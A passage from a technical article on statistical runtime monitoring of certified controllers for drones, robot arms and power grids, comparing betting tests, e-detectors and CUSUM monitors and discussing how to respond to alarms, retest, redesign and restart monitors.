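With the rising limit, the monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty episodes. Only 83 episodes would have become unsafe without a stop, so at least 54 alarms came in episodes where the arm would have stayed in the box anyway. These were not necessarily false alarms, since the fault may well have broken the barrier condition. The stops reduced the number of episodes in which the robot completed its task only from 12 to 10, because the faulty robot rarely succeeded even without them. Unnecessary stops would prevent more completions in a robot that succeeded more often.

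### What restarting every episode does to slow drift

Cao and colleagues' monitor resets wealth to 1 at the start of every episode. This suits a fault strong enough to show within a single episode, such as a rotated command. It is less suited to wear, because each flight may provide only a little evidence.

Suppose wear makes B rise slightly, so log wealth gains 0.5 on average over a flight. An alarm at α = 0.05 requires a gain of 3.0. If log wealth moves like a normal random walk whose variance is twice its average gain, as it does for a well-chosen bet with many small changes, about 1% of flights raise an alarm, and the first alarm comes after about 90 flights on average. Alarms at this rate would not look suspicious, because the guarantee allows up to 5% of flights to raise one when the certificate is valid.

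If the monitor instead carried its wealth from one flight to the next, it would need about six flights. This remains valid as long as the barrier condition holds at every step given the record of all earlier flights as well as the current one, and the monitor does not bet on the jump in B between flights.

Resetting also lets false alarms add up. At 5% per flight, an operator could see an average of up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 flights. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes if the operator wants a guarantee that covers them all. Dividing 5% equally among 1,000 flights raises each flight's alarm limit from 20 to 20,000, which makes slow drift even harder to detect.

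The e-detectors described earlier offer a better compromise. If the certificate is valid, the wealth at the end of a flight has expected value at most 1, so it can serve as that flight's factor in the e-detector's update. At a guaranteed average run length of 10,000 flights, the first-order delay for the worn drone is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 flights. The within-flight monitor can run alongside the e-detector to catch sudden faults.

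### Betting against a set of plausible models

Engineers often verify a controller using a model that gives the probability of each possible next state. A model estimated from limited data is never exactly right, so a monitor that tested whether it was would eventually raise an alarm over an unimportant error. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test the null hypothesis that, after every possible history, the true probabilities of the next state lie within a set of plausible models.

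A bet assigns a payoff to each possible next state. It is fair if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every plausible distribution. In the main example, a robot moves left or right along a line of cells. The model gives each intended move a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind from the left then raises the success probability of rightward moves to 0.95.

A bet that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for failure is fair, because its highest expected payoff under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If the robot always moves right, wealth grows to 20 in about 67 steps. A better bet pays, for each outcome, a guess at its true probability divided by its probability under the plausible distribution closest to that guess. With a correct guess of 0.95 for success, the closest plausible value is 0.85, so the bet pays 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 for success and 0.05/0.15 = 0.33 for failure.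 Wealth reaches 20 in about 59 steps with this bet.

The violation monitor for a scenario certificate is a special case with two outcomes and plausible values of V from 0 to 0.05. For a guess of 0.15, the closest plausible value is 0.05, which gives payoffs of 3 and 0.895, the same factors as in the running example. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for sets of this kind, given any monitor with a lifetime false-alarm limit, some betting monitor always raises its first alarm no later, so a designer who wants such a limit needs to consider only betting tests.

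The table compares several ways to learn a good bet from the record, tested on a line of 13 cells where the robot moves left 90% of the time. It gives the average number of steps to an alarm at α = 0.05.

| What the bet depends on | Best fixed bet of this kind | Bet learned during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Each transition separately | – | 2,100 |
| The model's predicted probabilities | 650 | 1,200 |
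| The predicted probabilities and the robot's position | 175 | 350 |
| The true effect of the wind, known in advance | 130 | – |

The first method is slow because it has to estimate the wind separately in every cell. The second shares evidence between cells but ignores direction, so it can miss the wind's effect. Moves to the right fail with probability 0.05 and moves to the left with probability 0.45. If the robot moves left and right equally often, the average is 0.25, exactly as the model predicts, and the errors cancel out. Uniform weighting missed the heated building's failure in a similar way.

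Kurečka and colleagues propose the third method, which runs 300 gamblers, each with randomly chosen weights for the available features, and averages their wealth. In theory, with infinitely many gamblers, the method's log wealth falls behind that of the best fixed weights by an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

The comparison covered 925 combinations of environment, modelling error and type of model, across 23 environments. Each had 300 runs of 10,000 steps. In 148 combinations the true system matched the model or lay within the plausible set, and no method's false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in any of them.

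Detection was measured on the runs in which a reference monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The proposed method, using only predicted probabilities as features, missed 5.0% of these runs. A method that scores the model's predictions missed 15.8%, and one that learns each transition separately missed 21.5%. Judging by the counts, the reference monitor itself missed roughly one faulty run in ten, and these figures exclude those runs.

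The advantage grew in the grid environments when the gamblers could also use the robot's coordinates. The method then detected the fault in 5.6 times as many runs as the one that learns each transition separately. However, the fault was wind, which pushes the robot in one direction and so shows up clearly in its coordinates. An operator who does not know what will go wrong cannot count on choosing such a suitable feature.

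### How the results compare with a violation log

The table shows the three monitors side by side, but their delays cannot be ranked because the systems, faults and step lengths all differ.

| | Giacobbe and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Kurečka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Change in the certificate's value | Change in the barrier's value | Next observed state |
| Null hypothesis | The expected value falls as required | The expected value does not rise | The next state's probabilities lie in the plausible set |
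| False-alarm guarantee | 5% for the whole run | 5% per episode on the benchmarks, 27% in the robot trial | 5% for the whole run |
| Example of a delay | 732 observations for 12% heating loss | Within 400 steps in 47% of episodes | 350 steps for wind on a line of cells |
| Main limits | Misses weak or rare failures; needs a good bound on the score | No memory between episodes; misses very fast failures | Needs finitely many states and features that suit the fault |

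The barrier monitor can be roughly compared with a violation log for one system, the neural-network controller of Cao and colleagues, which left its safe region in 42.9% of episodes. If the controller's certificate had guaranteed V ≤ 0.05, a well-chosen bet on violations alone would have gained about 0.63 units of log wealth per episode and reached an alarm at α = 0.05 after about five episodes. The barrier monitor raised an alarm in 47% of episodes, so it would have needed about two episodes. With such a severe fault, the barrier monitor raises an alarm only a few episodes sooner, but it can interrupt the first episode before the system becomes unsafe. The benefit could be much larger for smaller faults, where violations are rarer, but a signal at every step does not guarantee quick detection, as the weak feedback loss in the linear controller shows.

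Spatial weighting, the most successful idea in these experiments, does not transfer directly to a violation monitor. A barrier condition must hold in every state, so betting only where it seems to fail is valid, but a scenario certificate limits only the average over all scenarios. The temperature controller from the first section has a V of 0.16 in winter but 0.0475 over the year. A gambler who bet only in winter would reach a wealth of 100 after about 56 winter days. The alarm would correctly indicate that V is too high in winter, but the certificate never ruled that out.

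## What should an alarm trigger, and how is a new certificate obtained?

An alarm is useful only if the operator has decided beforehand how to respond. The response usually has four steps:

1. Switch to a fallback controller or to reduced operation.
2. Find out what has changed.
3. Retest the controller or design a new one.
4. Restart the monitor when a certified controller returns to service.

The fallback has to work in the conditions that raised the alarm, so its safety should not depend on the same scenarios as the certificate. A robot arm can simply lock its joints. Systems that cannot stop, such as an artificial pancreas that has to keep dosing, need a second, more cautious controller.

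Reduced operation also limits what the operator can learn. If the drone flies only in calm air after an alarm, its flights provide no evidence about storms, and a controller designed from those flights is certified only for calm air. The operator can keep the wind sensors running while the drone is grounded.

What the operator finds determines the next step:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Faulty sensor or logging error | Repair it and restart the monitor |
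| Fault that maintenance can remove, such as a worn bearing | Repair it and retest the same controller |
| Passing change, such as a week of storms | Stay with the fallback until it ends, then retest |
| Lasting change, but violations still seem rare | Retest the same controller |
| Lasting change with frequent violations | Redesign |
| Certificate false from the start | Correct the source of the scenarios and redesign |

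### Renewal on a schedule, on alarm, or both

An operator can also renew the certificate at fixed intervals. If the interval is 1,000 episodes, a sudden change is equally likely at any point in it, so the certificate stays false for 500 episodes on average. The CUSUM in the running example needs about 131 episodes to detect a jump to V = 0.15. By then the drone has violated its constraint about 20 times, compared with an average of 75 times before a scheduled renewal.

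Renewing the certificate on a schedule also uses more data than renewing it on alarm. If the environment changes once in 5,000 episodes on average, the schedule requires five controller redesigns and 4,765 fresh scenarios in that period, while renewal on alarm requires about one redesign.

The advantage of a schedule is that its delay doesn't depend on how far V has risen. The table gives the average number of episodes the drone flies on a false certificate.

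| Policy | V jumps to 0.15 | V jumps to 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal every 1,000 episodes | 500 | 500 |
| Renewal on alarm | 131 | 7,000 |
| Both | 120 | 480 |

The safest policy is to use both scheduled renewals and alarms. Scheduled renewals can reveal violations missing from the monitor's log if the operator measures outcomes more carefully during a renewal. To save data, the operator can retest on schedule and redesign only after a failed retest or an alarm.

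### Trigger rules that others have tried

Friedrich Solowjow, Sebastian Trimpe and colleagues developed a trigger rule called event-triggered learning for devices that share a network. A sender and a receiver run the same model of a moving system, and the sender transmits only when the model's prediction is too far off. An inaccurate model therefore causes too many transmissions. Nobody can compare the model with the true system directly, because the true system is unknown. *Event-triggered Learning for Resource-efficient Networked Control* (2018) instead compares the observed times between transmissions with those that the model predicts. *Event-triggered Pulse Control with Model Learning (if Necessary)* (2019) applies the same idea to control and starts learning a new model when

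|average of the last N intervals − expected interval| ≥ κ.

The expected interval comes from simulating the model. The designer sets κ through a confidence parameter. A large κ keeps bad models in use longer, and a small κ triggers learning more often when the model is perfect.

In a simulation in *Event-triggered Learning* (2019), the monitor had collected enough intervals by step 4,961. Their average was outside the expected range, so the monitor triggered learning. It then discarded the old intervals, and the new model needed fewer transmissions. The simulation tests the trigger but not the relearning, because it replaced the faulty model with the true one.

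*Hierarchical Event-triggered Learning for Cyclically Excited Systems* (2019) compares the whole distribution of intervals instead of the average. The test is one-sided because longer intervals than expected do no harm, which corresponds to ignoring benign drift. The paper also recommends waiting until the change is complete before learning. A certificate needs the same precaution, because scenarios collected during a change come from several distributions. If a robot arm's bearings keep wearing, the change is never complete. The operator can instead replace the bearings or design for the whole range of friction expected before the next service.

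Before committing to a redesign, an operator may want to know whether a new design would be any better. In *Deciding When to Decide*, Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026) test the null hypothesis that the current decision's objective value is within a set tolerance of the best achievable under present conditions. They assume that the form of the objective is known but not how the original planner weighted its parts, so they first infer weights that make the old decision optimal for the old data. They then use half of the new data to find the best new decision and the other half to compare it with the old one. Without this split, the new decision would look better partly because it was fitted to the same data used for the comparison.

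One experiment divided shelf space among three product groups. A harmless shift changed the products within each group but not the groups' shares of demand. When this shift was largest, Zheng and colleagues' method signalled that a new decision was needed in 6% of 50 runs, while two tests for any change in the data did so in every run. Another shift changed the best division of shelf space but barely affected the cost of the old one. The method detected the largest version of this shift in 68% of runs, while a test for increased cost, modelled on that of Podkopaev and Ramdas, detected it in 4%.

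Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to Atlanta's police zones, which stayed the same from December 2011 until March 2019. Their test first raised an alarm in June 2016, whereas a test for changed data raised one at every check. The new zones reduced workload imbalance by 43% and response times to urgent calls by 5.8%. This is evidence that a better plan existed in 2019, though not necessarily in June 2016. They leave explicit control of the error from repeated checks to future work.

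For a certified controller, such a test is most useful after benign drift. In calmer air, for example, a controller may remain safe but use more energy than necessary, and the test can establish whether a redesign would be worthwhile. It cannot replace a test of the certificate's claim, because a controller with V = 0.10 has to be taken out of service even if no better one exists.

### Retesting the same controller

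To certify an unchanged controller again, the operator reverses the null hypothesis and tries to reject the statement that V is at least ε. By the argument from the first section, a fixed controller whose V is at least ε completes n fresh, independent episodes without a violation with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep it at or below an error probability δ, the operator needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

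For ε = 0.05, this gives 89.8 at δ = 0.01 and 269.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶, so the operator needs 90 or 270 clean episodes. The number of design parameters does not appear in the formula because the operator fixed the controller before collecting the data.

A single violation fails this test, so even a good controller often fails. With V = 0.01, a fifth of the permitted rate, a controller has only a 40% chance of completing 90 episodes without a violation. The operator can allow a few violations by flying more episodes. The table gives these numbers of violations and episodes for ε = 0.05, along with the probability that a controller with V = 0.01 passes.

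| Violations allowed | Episodes at δ = 0.01 | Passes | Episodes at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 40% | 270 | 7% |
| 1 | 130 | 63% | 326 | 16% |
| 3 | 198 | 86% | 418 | 40% |

The operator has to choose a row before the test starts. If someone plans for 90 clean episodes, sees one violation and then extends the test to 130, a controller with V = 0.05 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 1% to 1.6%. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, the power-grid method described earlier, uses the same zero-violation formula and corrects for a similar choice. For a permitted rate of 0.15 and an error probability of 0.1, the formula requires 15 clean checks. The method chooses its sample size from eight options after seeing results, so it divides the error probability by eight,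 which raises the minimum to 27.

A betting test doesn't need a length fixed in advance. The gambler now bets that violations are rarer than ε. For a bet on V = 0.01, a clean episode multiplies wealth by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and a violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The controller passes when wealth reaches 1/δ. At δ = 0.01 this takes 112 clean episodes, and each violation adds 40 more. If V is 0.01, the test takes about 190 episodes on average, or 560 at δ = 10⁻⁶.

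Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, use this reversed bet to make a robot less cautious while it operates. The robot's safety filter keeps a margin to allow for errors in its model. It starts with a fallback margin that covers every possible error, while the monitor tests smaller ones. In their example, the null hypothesis is that the error exceeds the candidate margin with probability at least 0.1 at every step. Each error within the margin multiplies wealth by 1.05, and each larger error multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 steps without a larger error, wealth passes 20 and the robot has a certificate for the smaller margin, with a probability of false certification of at most 5%. Testing many margins at once does not increase this probability, because the evidence for a larger margin is never weaker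 than for a smaller one.

Such a certificate shows only that the risk was below the limit at some time before the test ended. In a simulation with stock prices, the risk for one certified margin later rose above the limit again. To use a margin now, Trakas and colleagues assume a known bound on how quickly the risk can grow.

They tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, with a 30% limit on the risk of exceeding the margin at each step. With the full margin, the robot took 54.4 seconds on average to complete its mission. In one setting, the most refined version of the method reduced this to 51.3 seconds, and the risk stayed within the limit at every step of every run. Two competing methods that control only the long-run average exceeded the limit in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs. But the time saved depends on having a good bound on how fast risk can grow, which an operator who doesn't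 yet understand the drift rarely has. With the crudest bound, the robot kept 97% of the full margin and saved almost no time.

Retesting the drone also relies on an assumption about how the distribution changes. If it keeps shifting, 270 clean flights are evidence about the period when they were flown, not about the following month.

After an alarm from a violation monitor, an unmodified controller will rarely pass a retest. At V = 0.01 the CUSUM almost never raises a false alarm, so most false alarms come from controllers with V close to 0.05, which a retest is designed to reject. Retests are more useful after a repair, when a temporary change ends, or when the alarm came from a monitor of wind or near misses.

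### Why data from before the alarm mislead

Recertifying with the episodes already on file can pass a controller that no longer meets its certificate, because most of those episodes may predate the drift. Suppose V jumps from 0.01 to 0.15 and the alarm comes 131 flights later. The last 1,000 flights then contain about 869 × 0.01 + 131 × 0.15 = 28 violations. If V had been 0.05 throughout, the probability of 28 or fewer violations would be below one in a thousand. A retest on these flights would therefore pass the controller, even though it now violates its constraint three times as often as the certificate allows.

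A redesign has the same problem, because only 131 of the last 953 scenarios come from the new distribution. Even a valid bound of 0.05 on the average violation probability over all 953 would allow V to be as high as 0.36 under the new distribution.

Keeping only the latest flights introduces the opposite bias, because the monitor stopped when violations had accumulated. Any record that takes the CUSUM from its last reset to the threshold is about 10,000 times as probable under V = 0.15 as under V = 0.05. Since this factor is nearly the same for all such records, the flights before a false alarm look almost exactly like those before a real one. About 15% of the flights contain violations in either case, so these flights cannot be used to tell whether the alarm was false.

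The CUSUM estimates when the change happened, because its last reset marks the starting point that best fits the higher rate. In the 16-flight record from the CUSUM section, S was last zero after flight 12, so the estimate is flight 13. This estimate is imprecise because ten clean flights change S by only 1.1, so dates a dozen flights apart can fit almost equally well. The operator can still use it to find the relevant entries in the maintenance log, where a new tyre or a software update may explain the alarm.

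The simplest way to obtain a new certificate is to discard all scenarios collected before the alarm and collect new ones once the change is complete. If episodes are independent, the timing of the alarm does not bias those that follow. Scheduled renewals have no stopping-rule bias, but their data can still mix old and new conditions.

### Designing a new controller

A redesign at the original risk level and confidence takes 953 fresh scenarios. A stricter certificate with ε = 0.001 would take 47,632 by the same formula, or more than five years of flights at one an hour, day and night. Retesting an existing controller at the same ε and δ = 10⁻⁶ requires at least 13,809 clean episodes.

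A simulator can produce that many scenarios in an afternoon, but the resulting certificate applies to the simulated distribution. If the operator has not updated the simulator since the drift, the new certificate describes conditions that no longer exist.

Simulated scenarios and old flight records can still help the designer choose a controller, as long as fresh episodes then certify it. The retest formula holds for any controller fixed before the test, however it was chosen. One option is to adjust the simulator to the new conditions, use it to design the controller, and retest that controller on real flights. The retest takes at least 270 clean episodes for ε = 0.05, and about 560 on average with the betting test if V is 0.01. This saves data compared with 953 new scenarios, but the new controller has to fly before it has a certificate, so the test flights need supervision or a backup.

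Operators who redesign often can learn from earlier designs how many scenarios they need. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) uses the sample size and violation probability of each earlier design to estimate the effective number of support constraints, which determines the next sample size. If every design has the same number of support constraints, the sample size almost surely ends up differing from the best possible value by at most one.

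They also tested the method on a robot that plans a path between moving obstacles. They gave recent designs more weight to follow the changing distribution. The violation probability stayed below the target of 0.1 in about 90% of the 100 designs, as intended. In another problem, where the number of support constraints varied widely, the method missed its 90% goal. Berger and Jungers prove convergence only for a fixed distribution, and a 90% success rate is a much weaker guarantee than a confidence parameter of one in a million. Each design also needs a measurement of V, which took 10,000 extra samples per design in two experiments without moving obstacles. The method therefore suits problems where scenarios are easy to obtain and the optimisation is slow.

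### Repairing a learned controller

For a neural-network controller, a full redesign may be unnecessary. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) retrain the controller and its barrier certificate on states where a monitor found a failure. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. The original controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised this to 96.61%. Adding states where the barrier certificate's conditions failed raised it to 99.13%, even though the monitor that also checked those conditions flagged fewer states (548 compared with 878). A barrier condition can fail before an accident, while the controller still has time to act differently.

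Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for repaired controllers and note that a repair could make a controller worse. Their figures are averages over 50 runs, which is too few for a certificate like the one in the running example. The figures also measure the share of time spent in safe states, not the share of flights without a violation.

Cao and colleagues retrained their systems after the alarms described in the previous section. The table compares three versions of each system.

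| | No stop | Stop at the alarm | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network controller: unsafe episodes | 42.9% | 22.7% | 0.04% |
| Robot arm: unsafe episodes | 46% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Robot arm: tasks completed | 7% | 6% | 56% |

Unlike stopping the robot arm, retraining also restored its ability to work. The disturbed oscillator had never left its safe region, so its behaviour did not need repair, and retraining only the barrier certificate made the alarms disappear.

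These results are encouraging, but all three columns for the robot arm use the same starting positions, and for the other systems the retrained versions started from the same states as before. An operator would still need to retest the repaired controller on fresh episodes, keeping it fixed throughout.

### When the new controller changes its own surroundings

Scenarios recorded under the old controller may not represent what the new one will face. Wind does not depend on the controller, but a faster drone may use more battery charge, take different routes, or carry heavier loads because its owner trusts it more. Human drivers may leave less room for a car that brakes more smoothly.

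A test of the power-grid method compared two ways of sharing the same electricity demand among power plants. The old policy scaled all plants in proportion, while the new one minimised cost without considering what would happen if a line failed. Under the new policy, the share of possible line failures that would overload the grid rose from 30% to 61%. Of the cases then skipped by a screening rule calibrated under the old policy, 16.6% were dangerous, above the permitted 15%. When the operator audited a random sample under the new policy, 4.3% of the unchecked cases were dangerous. This required a full calculation for 84% of all cases instead of 54%.

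This method effectively issues a new certificate for every control window and never relies on an old sample. If there are too few audits to support a certificate, it checks every case. This happens even at a permitted rate of 5% on the smallest of the three test grids, which has 173 possible line failures. Frequent recertification therefore needs either a high permitted rate or many cases per window. The experiments used a permitted rate of 15% and a confidence of only 90% per window.

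For the drone, the remedy is to fly the new controller under supervision and retest it on those flights. If it fails, the designer adds scenarios recorded under the new controller and tries again. Each new attempt uses up part of the permitted error, and so does repeating a failed retest. Twenty attempts at δ = 0.01 could give an unsafe controller an 18% chance of passing at least once.

### Setting the threshold from costs

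With the cost of a redesign known, the operator can choose how sensitive the monitor should be. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm, C_v the cost of a violation and λ the probability that a change begins in a given episode. (In earlier sections, λ was a gambler's stake.) After a change V is q, and the drone produces q − ε more violations per episode than the certificate allows, for about ln A / D episodes. The average cost per episode is then

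C_f / A + λ · C_v · (q − ε) · ln A / D.

The first term falls as A grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives the cheapest run length:

A = C_f · D / (λ · C_v · (q − ε)).

Suppose a false alarm leads to a redesign with 953 scenarios, a violation is as bad as using 100 scenarios, and a change occurs every 5,000 episodes on average. With q = 0.15 and D = 0.0703, A is about 33,500 and the first-order delay is 148 episodes. The table gives losses per episode, measured in scenarios.

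| Run length A | False alarms | Extra violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 33,500 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The total hardly changes between 10,000 and 100,000, so rough estimates of the costs are good enough. Setting A too high does less harm than setting it too low, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of A.

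In the formula, A is the true run length. A CUSUM with threshold ln A has a run length much longer than A, so in the running example a threshold of about 7.0, rather than 10.4, is enough for a run length of 33,500. The lower threshold shortens the delay by almost 50 episodes. The formula also assumes that changes are rare compared with the delay and that V equals ε between changes. If V is normally 0.01, a change adds 0.14 violations per episode instead of 0.10, and the best A drops to about 24,000.

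The formula stops being useful at very high violation costs. If a violation costs as much as 100,000 scenarios, the best A is about 33 episodes. At that cost, the system needs a much smaller ε rather than a more sensitive monitor.

### After the restart

A run-length guarantee covers the time to the first false alarm. After that alarm, the operator restarts the monitor. The new period has its own guarantee only if the monitor starts from zero and the controller again has a valid certificate.

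For an e-detector that sums the wealth of all its gamblers, the guarantee also covers repeated alarms. While V stays at or below ε, each episode adds at most one unit to expected total wealth. Each false alarm removes at least A units, because the monitor discards its wealth when it restarts. The expected number of false alarms in m episodes is therefore at most m/A. Over 100,000 flights with A at 10,000, an operator should expect no more than ten false alarms. A guarantee on the average run length alone allows false alarms to cluster. For example, the monitor described earlier raises an alarm on its first flight half the time, and it would have the same chance of doing so after every restart.

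A lifetime limit on the probability of a false alarm covers all restarts together. If each period uses an α of 0.01, the probability of at least one false alarm could reach 18% over twenty periods. To keep the total at 0.01, the operator can give the first period half of α, the next a quarter, and so on. Each restart then doubles the alarm limit, which delays detection of a jump to 0.15 by about ten more episodes. Trakas and colleagues use shares that shrink more slowly. For the tenth test, their rule would add about 70 episodes to the drone's delay, compared with 99 for repeated halving.

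The confidence parameters of successive certificates also add up, but with ten redesigns at one in a million each, the total is at most one in 100,000.

Monitors of disturbances and near misses need new reference data at every restart. If the conformal test still ranks new gusts against those from the original design, it will soon raise another alarm about a change that the new certificate already covers. The new design scenarios can replace the old reference data, and the near-miss limit has to be recalculated from them.
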